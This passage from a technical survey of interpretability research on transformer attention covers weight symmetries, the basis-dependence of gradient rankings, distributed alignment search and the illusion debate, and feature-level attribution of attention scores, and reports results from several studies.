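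*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that no other change to the weights of ordinary attention preserves its output, apart from renumbering the heads. The theorem requires all the matrices to have full rank and every head to have a different QK map, which is almost always true. The QK and OV maps therefore determine what a head computes in a standard layer without biases.

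### How rotation and sharing restrict the freedom

With rotary positions, the attention score includes the matrix $R_{j-i}$ between the query and the key, so $B$ and its inverse cancel only if $B$ commutes with every $R_{j-i}$. Tran and colleagues prove that $B$ can then only rotate and rescale each coordinate pair separately, which leaves two free parameters per pair, or $d_k$ in total instead of $d_k^2$. Rotary positions do not rotate the values, so any invertible change of basis is still allowed for them.

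This restriction also lets a researcher remove the contribution of one rotation speed and get the same result in every equivalent version of the model, because the unscaled score is a sum with one term per coordinate pair and no allowed change of $B$ alters any term. The result of removing only one coordinate of a pair still depends on the version.

In grouped-query attention, all heads in a group must use the same $B$ because they share keys. The same applies to values, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes for rotations. The table uses the dimensions Morrow gives for one layer of Llama 2 70B, with 64 query heads, 8 groups and $d_k=128$.

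| Query–key design | Free numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys, no rotation | $64\times128^2$ | 1,048,576 |
| Shared keys, no rotation | $8\times128^2$ | 131,072 |
| Separate keys, rotary positions | $64\times128$ | 8,192 |
| Shared keys, rotary positions | $8\times128$ | 1,024 |

Llama 2 70B has both restrictions, so the last row describes the actual model. Sharing also gives the heads in a group the same value coordinates, so a researcher can compare their result vectors entry by entry. But adding these vectors does not give the group's contribution, because each head has its own output block.

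Other modifications to the head restrict the freedom to change coordinates too. If a model normalises queries and keys, a change of coordinates must also preserve their relative lengths. An output gate that scales each coordinate separately prevents mixing between value coordinates, so individual value coordinates are more meaningful than in an ordinary head.

The remaining freedom in the weights does not affect predictions, but training still moves the weights along it. Morrow trained small models on Shakespeare and tracked $W_QW_Q^\top-W_KW_K^\top$, which stays constant under idealised gradient descent. It stayed nearly constant with ordinary stochastic gradient descent but changed substantially with AdamW. Rewriting the weights in balanced coordinates every 200 steps of AdamW training did not change the overall loss.

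### Gradient rankings in equivalent models

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested whether common measures of a head's importance depend on this arbitrary choice. Kim multiplied a head's query weights by a number $c$ and divided its key weights by $c$. The model's predictions stay the same, but the gradient with respect to the query weights is divided by $c$ and the gradient with respect to the key weights is multiplied by $c$. By choosing $c$ separately for each head, a researcher can produce any ranking of heads by gradient size, provided the gradients are not zero.

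In 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, Kim ranked the heads of each layer by gradient size before and after rescaling. In the median test, only one of the three top-ranked heads remained in the top three. Kim also used the rankings to remove the 15% of heads that seemed least important across a whole model. In the most extreme case, an ELECTRA film review classifier, the two rankings gave lists of 22 heads that differed in 4. Removing the heads on one list left an accuracy of 50.92%, close to chance, while removing those on the other left 94.84%.

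Kim chose the rescalings, so these results show what can happen rather than what usually happens. Balancing the query and key weights of eight public models required factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. Even mild rescaling changed the rankings in tests on DistilBERT, a small BERT model. The average overlap between the top three heads was 79% with mild rescaling and 51% with strong rescaling.

Ranking heads by the effect of removing them gave the same top three in all 66 tests. Attribution patching also avoids the problem if it treats a query as a whole, because $B$ cancels from its estimate:

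$$(B\,\Delta q)^\top\Big(B^{-\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial q}\Big)=\Delta q^\top\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial q}$$

The estimate for one query coordinate, however, can change when $B$ mixes coordinates.

### Predicting a head's role from its weights

A measure that is the same in every equivalent version of a model can still be a poor guide to what a head does. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, tested one that compares the part of the QK map that changes with distance to the part that does not:

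$$\rho=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal D}\frac{\|W_Q^\top(R_n-I)W_K\|_F^2}{\|W_Q^\top W_K\|_F^2}$$

The set $\mathcal D$ contains the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. If $\rho$ is zero, the head's scores are the same at all these distances. A head can have a low $\rho$ if its scores depend on slowly rotating pairs.

Induction heads match tokens at any distance, so Bento expected them to have low $\rho$. Bento measured how strongly each head behaved as an induction head on repeated random tokens and compared this score with $\rho$.

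| Model | Rank correlation with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

The correlations are substantial given that $\rho$ is computed without any text. A low $\rho$ is not enough to identify an induction head, since many heads with low $\rho$ do something else. Bento calls a low value necessary for induction, which is a stronger claim than correlations in four models can establish. The measure also gives equal weight to directions that real text rarely produces, and it can change when every score in a row shifts by the same amount, even though such a shift has no effect on attention.

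Bento also used $\rho$ to choose which heads to modify in Mistral-7B. YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, changes the speeds of rotation. Applying YaRN to all heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.63 to 19.37 on texts of 512 tokens. Applying it only to the half of the heads with the highest $\rho$ raised it to 12.92. Changing fewer heads would probably raise perplexity less whichever heads were chosen, and Bento reports no comparison with a random half.

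## Intervening on part of an activation, 2023 to 2026

Researchers often want to change one piece of information in an activation and leave the rest alone. The simplest way is to copy a few coordinates from the source run, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of basis. Suppose a site has the value $(0,0)^\top$ in the base run and $(1,1)^\top$ in the source run, and the output is its dot product with the readout vector $(1,1)^\top$. Copying the first coordinate gives an output of 1. Rotating the basis by 45 degrees doesn't change the function the network computes, but the source value and the readout vector both become $(\sqrt2,0)^\top$, so copying the first coordinate gives 2.

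### Learning which subspace to copy

Distributed alignment search (DAS) avoids this problem by learning a subspace instead of using the given coordinates. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method. They rotate the activation, copy some of the rotated coordinates from the source run, and rotate back. If $a_b$ and $a_s$ are the values in the base and source runs, the patched value is

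$$a'=a_b+PP^\top(a_s-a_b)$$

The $k$ columns of $P$ are orthonormal and span the subspace that the patch copies. The part of the activation orthogonal to this subspace keeps its base value. In the example above, $P=(1,1)^\top/\sqrt2$ gives an output of 2 in either basis.

To choose $P$, the researcher proposes an algorithm and computes the answer $y_{b,s}$ it gives when one of its variables takes its value from the source input. Gradient descent then minimises

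$$\mathcal L(P)=-\sum_{b,s}\log p\big(y_{b,s}\mid b,\ \mathrm{do}(a=a')\big)$$

The network's weights stay fixed, and only $P$ changes. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In the original method, the researcher has to choose $k$, the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this size as well.

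In the earlier network that added three digits, two neurons together encoded the sum of the first two digits, and a simple formula recovered it. In a trained network, the right coordinates are unknown. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. The proposed algorithm first checks each pair for equality, then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS reached 100% accuracy on its training examples, while the best alignment found by searching groups of neurons reached 60%.

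A perfect score doesn't prove that a subspace represents the variable being tested. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, a 256-dimensional subspace scored 100% as a representation of whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". A second search split this subspace into separate representations of the two words and scored 98%, so BERT may store only the words there and compute the relation later. The same check on the equality network scored 51%, close to chance, so that network seems to store equality itself.

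### The dormant-pathway dispute

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that intervening on a learned direction can produce the right output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into the hidden vector $(x,0,x)^\top$ and takes its dot product with $(0,2,1)^\top$, so the output is $x$. The input affects the output only through the third hidden number. The first is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but cannot affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

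The direction $(1,1,0)^\top/\sqrt2$ combines the disconnected and dormant numbers. Patching along it from $x=5$ into $x=1$ changes the hidden vector from $(1,0,1)^\top$ to $(3,2,1)^\top$. The output becomes 5, as if the patch had copied the input, but the third number has not changed. The patch used variation in the first number to activate the second.

Feed-forward layers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, $W_{\text{out}}$ maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 residual coordinates, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the name-completion task to find directions for the order of the two names. They searched the feed-forward activations in layer 8 (counted from zero), which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and the residual stream just after that layer. They tested the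 directions on new names and sentence templates. In the table, a fall of more than 100% in the logit difference means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that $W_{\text{out}}$ passes on | 13.5% | 0.2% |
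| Whole residual vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers' queries use | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The feed-forward direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the residual direction keeps most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the feed-forward layer may instead contain two real signals that normally cancel. They consider this unlikely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

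They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, such as one that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They showed that, in layers 20 to 35, the weight edits that Meng and colleagues use to overwrite facts closely resemble interventions on one direction. The one-direction interventions almost completely failed without their disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact.

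In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion". They argue that natural activations generally vary in directions that don't affect the next step, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part too. In the toy network, they split $(0,0,1)^\top$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call faithful, and keep only the part that affects the output, $(0,0.4,0.2)^\top$. Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction seems to fail the test.

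This counterexample depends on leaving the shortened vector at length 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace that the remaining part spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5, so the faithful direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction and both remaining parts point along it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the feed-forward and residual directions gave different results.

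Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of the prompts right. A logit difference can also fall by half without changing an answer, for example when the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already replied to this kind of objection by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that reliably supplies about half of the change matters even if it never flips the answer alone.

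In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair. Such a direction may only make the model return the source answer, and Wu and colleagues expect it to fail on other facts.

Wu and colleagues' own search for the order of the names gave similar results, with accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward activations. They also found that the signal is spread across heads. The attention layer's whole output scored about 48%, but no single head in layer 8 scored above zero, and two of the S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10, together scored less than 20%.

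### Nonlinear alignment maps

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the change of coordinates to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a valid abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

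1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron and leave at least one spare per layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

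The theorem covers swaps whose inserted values come from runs on actual inputs, including runs with earlier swaps of the same kind. The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If a layer's activations identify the input, they determine everything the algorithm would compute from it. An invertible map can put the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and keep the remaining information in others. After a swap, the inverse map can send the new combination to activations that produce the required answer, so the map itself carries out the algorithm, regardless of what the network computes.

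The experiments used reversible neural networks as maps. On the equality task, linear maps scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, which suggests that the third layer no longer represents the equality variables linearly. Nonlinear maps scored close to 100% in all three layers, so their scores did not indicate where the variables were. They also scored above 80% in a network with random weights.

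On the name-completion task, nonlinear maps reached 100% in randomly initialised Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem does not cover these results, because an untrained model does not solve the task. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training. A linear map approached 100% only at the end of training, roughly in line with the model's own performance.

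The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. The nonlinear map failed when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. On the equality task, its score also stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object and makes all comparisons at the end. They don't conclude that linear maps are always right. A researcher needs some reason to expect a variable to be stored linearly, and a high score from a flexible map doesn't provide one.

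### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Restricting the map to one direction doesn't remove every problem. In Makelov and colleagues' table, copying the learned residual direction lowers the logit difference by 140.7%, while copying the entire residual vector lowers it by 123.6%. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how one direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector.

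Let $\Delta=a_s-a_b$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation. The measure is the logit of the source answer minus that of the base answer. To first order, copying along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by

$$e(d)=(g^\top d)(d^\top\Delta)$$

For any set of directions $d_1,\dots,d_n$ at right angles that spans the whole space, these effects add up to the effect of copying everything:

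$$\sum_{m=1}^{n}(g^\top d_m)(d_m^\top\Delta)=g^\top\Delta$$

If $g=(3,-2)^\top$ and $\Delta=(1,1)^\top$, changing both coordinates has an effect of 3 − 2 = 1. Changing only the first has an effect of 3, and changing only the second has an effect of −2. The first coordinate alone has a larger effect than both together because the second coordinate's negative effect is left out. This larger effect doesn't show that the first coordinate represents the variable more cleanly.

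The best single direction lies halfway between $g$ and $\Delta$. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, and is less than 90 degrees, its effect relative to the whole is

$$\frac{e_{\max}}{g^\top\Delta}=\frac12\left(1+\frac1{\cos\theta}\right)$$

In the example, this ratio is 3.05. At exactly 90 degrees, the whole has no first-order effect, but the halfway direction still has one. This is another instance of the dormant pathway, with $\Delta$ as the disconnected direction and $g$ as the dormant one.

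### The same search with a different objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this account on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last layer's residual vector at the final position, just before the final normalisation and the unembedding. Copying this whole vector from the source run reproduces that run's output, so the patch's effect equals the total effect $T$ of changing the input.

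Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one direction at this site with different objectives, starting from the same random directions. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the effect of the DAS direction exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$. When they instead used squared error to match each prompt pair's total effect, the median distance from $T$ was 3.0%. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable, so it favours a direction that pushes the output further than the source input does.

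The angle predicted the largest effect a direction could have. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of 3.3 times $T$. Predictions made before training were typically within 2.1% to 5.6% of the largest effect that a separate search found. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, whose soft cap on the logits makes the first-order estimate less accurate.

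On a name-completion task with twenty possible names, no single direction exceeded $T$ in any model, although subspaces of 16 or more dimensions did. Cross-entropy also stayed lower in some tasks where the base answer was already very improbable, because reducing that answer's logit further then barely lowers the loss.

### Effects that pass through attention

Inside the network, most single sites carry only part of the total effect, so Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with copying the whole residual vector at the same site. In six models with up to a billion parameters, DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, by a median of 0.14 $T$. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole vector had no significant positive effect, alone or combined with one other part of the sentence in the same layer. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 0.04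 $T$.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless changes to an activation from "pernicious" ones that activate hidden pathways.

Much of the excess passes through later attention weights. Suppose the source changes a site's vector by $(4,0)^\top$, and a later head's score for that position has gradient $(0,4)^\top$ with respect to that vector. Copying the whole vector doesn't change the score. Copying only the component along $(1,1)^\top/\sqrt2$ raises it by 8, which could increase the attention weight from 0.02 to 0.98. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention patterns at their base values, DAS's total excess fell by 58%, while the effect of copying the whole vector fell by 10%.

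The choice of training objective mattered here too. When the squared-error target was $T$, training still gave effects above those of the whole vector, by a median of 0.09 $T$. When the target was the whole vector's effect at each site, training gave effects close to it. Such a match is not independent evidence that the direction carries the variable, because the direction was trained to produce it.

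Some published rankings should therefore be reinterpreted. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS scores two to three times as high as copying the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's released code swaps base and source token positions, which affects 19 tasks. DAS still led after they corrected this, but its lead consisted of effects beyond those produced by copying the whole vector at the same places.

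### A check for reporting learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole vector at the same site, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, and give a confidence interval.
2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to this reference. If it is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
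3. If only the learned direction has an effect reliably above zero, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with later attention frozen. The table shows the results of the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B for the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." The model has to complete "This movie is". Effects are in units of $T$.

| Site | Learned effect | Whole-vector effect | Ratio | Learned effect with attention frozen |
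|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | About 0 | | 0.006 |
| Final vector | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At "cherished", nearly all of the excess depends on attention. At the final vector none of it does, because no attention layer follows.

The check measures the size of an effect, so it can miss an illusory direction. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the illusory direction and the whole vector both change the output from 1 to 5, so the ratio is 1. A low ratio isn't evidence against a direction either, because the reference can include an effect that the site has only in combination with another part of the sentence.

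### What counts as evidence

Wu and colleagues treat high interchange accuracy on examples not used in the search as the main evidence that a subspace carries a variable. They cite an earlier study of the language model Alpaca that reached about 85% even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) interprets a perfect score for every variable to mean that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues point out that several algorithms can align with the same network, so even a perfect score would not identify a unique explanation. They also ask for a justified limit on the alignment map.

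Makelov and colleagues also want evidence about the mechanism. They showed that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small write to the residual direction. This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They recommend searching the residual stream rather than feed-forward activations, because every earlier contribution at that position must pass through the residual stream.

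Tanyel and Ayvaz accept the effect of copying the whole vector as evidence of what the network does at a site, but they don't count a larger effect from a learned direction as stronger evidence. By their standard, the residual direction's effect is 17 percentage points larger than the whole vector's because of the choice of direction. This is consistent with the evidence that the name movers use this direction, or something close to it.

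## Explaining attention patterns by features, 2025 to 2026

In the film review, most of a learned direction's effect at "cherished" passed through later attention weights. This kind of experiment shows that later heads changed where they attended, but it doesn't identify which information in their queries and keys was responsible. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to identify that information by splitting attention scores into contributions from features. A feature here is one of many directions in a sparse dictionary. A separately trained network learns these directions by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few of them. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as the names of aunts and uncles.

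### Why attribution graphs freeze attention

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another and the logits on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built such graphs by replacing a model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. In an 18-layer model, the largest replacement gave the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. For each graph, they added back the remaining errors and froze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors, so the replacement matches the original model exactly on that prompt.

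Freezing attention makes the interactions between features linear. Let $a_s$ be the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and let $w_{s\to t}$ be the combined weight of all frozen paths from $s$ to a later feature $t$. The input to $t$ before its nonlinearity is then

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Each term in the sum is one edge of the graph, and tokens and errors are also sources. If the attention patterns could change with the features, one feature's effect would depend on which others were active, and no single number could describe an edge.

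The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by ablation. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing the first feature changed the second. Errors in predicting the effects of edits grew over successive layers.

A graph built with frozen attention doesn't show why a head attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the earlier token to the logit of "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that token. The 2021 account of induction heads had already explained this step in small models. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph has an edge from the "B" in the list of options to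 the answer "B", but it doesn't show how the model picked B over A and C. It also doesn't show which heads carried the effect, because each edge sums the effects of all heads.

### Splitting a score into feature pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap with QK attribution. They trained sparse autoencoders, a common kind of sparse dictionary, on the residual stream at every layer. If feature $n$ has direction $f_n$ and activation $a_n^i$ at position $i$, the residual vector is

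$$x_i=\sum_n a_n^i f_n+b+\varepsilon_i$$

where $b$ is a constant bias and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Substituting this into both sides of the score gives

$$\sqrt{d_k}\,s_{ij}=\sum_{m,n}a_m^ia_n^j\,f_m^\top W_{QK}f_n+\sum_m a_m^i f_m^\top W_{QK}(b+\varepsilon_j)+\sum_n a_n^j(b+\varepsilon_i)^\top W_{QK}f_n+(b+\varepsilon_i)^\top W_{QK}(b+\varepsilon_j)$$

The first sum has one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 such terms for one pair of tokens, so researchers sort them by size and read the largest. The other terms contain a bias or an error on at least one side. Researchers first have to make the normalisation before the head linear. With rotary positions, the contribution of a feature pair also depends on the distance between the tokens.

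A score can combine several independent matches. In a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" features in the query interact with "token after Mary" features in the key, while "name of aunt or uncle" features interact with each other. The cross terms are weak. With made-up numbers, the contributions might be

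| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Query: name of aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 |

This table has rank 2, so no single pair of query and key directions can account for the score of 5. Patching only one of the two matches would leave the other in place.

Some terms do not affect where the head attends. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which uses a dictionary shared across layers, splits each vector into an average and a part specific to the token. If $\mu$ is the average and $\delta_i=x_i-\mu$, the unscaled score becomes

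$$\mu^\top W_{QK}\mu+\mu^\top W_{QK}\delta_j+\delta_i^\top W_{QK}\mu+\delta_i^\top W_{QK}\delta_j$$

The term $\mu^\top W_{QK}\delta_j$ picks out tokens that the head attends to regardless of the query, and the last term picks out particular query-key pairs. The other two terms are the same for every key position, so without rotary position embeddings they cancel in the softmax. They can still be large, so a list sorted by size may begin with terms that don't affect the attention pattern. The interactions between individual features were quite sparse, which makes sorted lists practical.

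### Each head's share of an edge

To find out which heads matter for an edge, Kamath and colleagues divide its attention-mediated part among them. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the contribution of head $h$ is

$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(f_t^\top W_{OV}^h f_s\big)\,A_{ij}^h$$

The factor in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV map turns the source direction into the target direction. Suppose both features have direction $e_1$ and activation 1, with the source at position 1 and the target at position 3. The toy head contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. A second head with the same OV map but an attention weight of 0.25 contributes 1, so the toy head accounts for two thirds of the attention-mediated effect.

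This division works because the two features are only one layer apart. Between distant features, a path can pass through a head in each layer or skip the layer. With 12 heads, each layer gives 13 options, so five layers allow $13^5$ = 371,293 paths. Placing features after every layer breaks long paths into short ones, but the feed-forward layers are then no longer replaced by a transcoder, so attributions through them are not linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

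### Interventions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward had two main interactions, one matching names in general and the other matching names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with the largest shares, about 3% to 10% of all heads. Only in these heads' score calculations, they scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features of "Sally" on the key side, leaving the value vectors unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. When they froze the patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, probably because freezing prevented self-repair.

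In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features. The query bias gives them this tendency on any text, and features for answering a multiple-choice question strengthen it. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and in further runs also added them to option A or C. They report that these experiments confirmed the mechanism. It is still unclear where the "correct answer" features come from, because error terms hide most of the input from other tokens.

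A yes-or-no question shows why the identity of the head matters. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer receive input from much the same features at "banana", but through different heads, so the feature-level edges do not explain the difference. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does so when it does not. On the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature in these heads' queries. Attention fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head from either group could also reverse the answer.

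These experiments support the explanations more strongly than the attributions alone do, because editing particular features in particular heads changes both attention and the answer. However, the experiments are case studies of a few prompts.

### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains the score at one position, but the softmax makes that position's attention weight depend on the scores at all other positions too. In the toy head, position 1 has a score of $\ln2$ and a weight of 0.5. If the scores at positions 2 and 3 rose from 0 to $\ln4$, the weight of position 1 would fall to 2/(2 + 4 + 4) = 0.2, although its score and the feature pairs that produce it would be unchanged. To explain the fall, a researcher has to inspect the attributions at the other positions as well. Kamath and colleagues say they have no automatic way to find the important ones.

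ACC++, the method Franco and colleagues used to trace separate circuits for each name-completion prompt, explains the attention weight instead. It requires no dictionary of features. It uses the singular value decomposition of the QK map,

$$W_{QK}=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top$$

which pairs each query direction $u_k$ with one key direction $v_k$. The search then has four steps:

1. Choose a head, a query position $i$ and a key position $j$ with a large weight $A_{ij}$.
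2. Write the residual vector at $i$ as a sum of the outputs of earlier heads and feed-forward layers and the token embedding. Project each output onto each $u_k$. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to $A_{ij}$.
4. Remove candidates from the largest estimate downwards, recomputing the softmax each time, until $A_{ij}$ falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

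A separate search removes signals from the keys, using the directions $v_k$. For the name-completion task, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight each position would get under uniform attention.

The estimate in step 3 is an integrated gradient. If candidate $m$ adds $c_{mn}$ to the scaled score of position $n$, it is

$$\mathrm{IG}_m=\int_0^1A_{ij}(t)\Big(c_{mj}-\sum_nA_{in}(t)\,c_{mn}\Big)\,dt$$

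where $A(t)$ is the pattern after all scores are multiplied by $t$. A candidate that raises every score equally gets an estimate of zero. Unlike the single gradient in attribution patching, the integral includes the region where the softmax is not yet saturated.

*Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, by Franco and Crovella, described the original version of the method, which replaced the softmax with a linear measure, the score at $j$ minus the average score at the other positions. Like the softmax, this measure stays the same when every score changes by the same amount, but it can overrate changes at positions that have almost no attention weight. Suppose three positions have scores of 4, 3 and −6. One signal contributes 1 to the first score, and another contributes −6 to the third.

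| Signal removed | Linear measure of its contribution | Weight on position 1 before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 at position 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| −6 at position 3 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The linear measure ranks the second signal higher, although removing it hardly changes the weight. With the real softmax, the average circuit for name completion in GPT-2 small shrank from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 components and 154 connections. In Gemma 2 2B, the connections fell from 7,086 to 215. Part of the reduction comes from no longer choosing components and directions separately, as the older method did.

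Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) also split scores by earlier component in *Every Component is a Lookup*. They rate each component by the standard deviation of its contributions across key positions. This rating has the same weakness, giving 0.47 to the first signal in the example and 2.83 to the second. The method still recovered the three head-to-head connections they tested in the GPT-2 small name-completion circuit and identified whether each passed through queries, keys or values.

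ACC++ selects signals whose removal lowers the attention weight, so their effect on the model's output is stronger evidence than that drop. Removing or boosting the signals substantially changed performance on the name-completion task, while doing the same with random signals had much weaker effects. The edited residual vectors had a cosine similarity near 0.99 with the originals, so general damage is unlikely to explain the change.

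Most signals use a single direction, but they are not always easy to describe. A language model described each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and a second step tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. The descriptions reliably passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. A description can pass without being accurate, because it only has to do better than chance. ACC++ also stops tracing signals at feed-forward layers, so it can identify which layer produced a signal but not what caused it to do so.

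### Finding the subspace for a chosen feature

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature that the researcher already has in mind. For each query, they collect keys that match it on that feature and keys that do not, with everything else as similar as possible. They then subtract the average products:

$$\Delta C=\mathbb E[qk^\top\mid\text{match}]-\mathbb E[qk^\top\mid\text{no match}]$$

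Suppose a query is $(z,w)^\top$, where $z$ is 1 or −1 and marks the feature of interest. A matching key has the same $z$, and a non-matching key has $-z$. The second coordinates have the same average product $c$ in both cases, and $z$ is independent of them. Then

$$\Delta C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&c\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&c\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The unrelated match cancels and the feature remains. The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the feature's subspace in the queries and in the keys, and the number of large singular values gives the feature's dimension.

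In small trained heads with known features, the method recovered the right dimensions as long as the features together needed no more dimensions than the head had. When they needed more, the method mixed features together and recovered the wrong dimensions.

Lee and colleagues then studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B that attend to list items of a requested category. In Llama, each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, needed one dimension. They swapped this five-dimensional part of the keys between an item of the requested category and another item. Much, but not all, of the attention moved to the other item, far more than when they swapped a random subspace.

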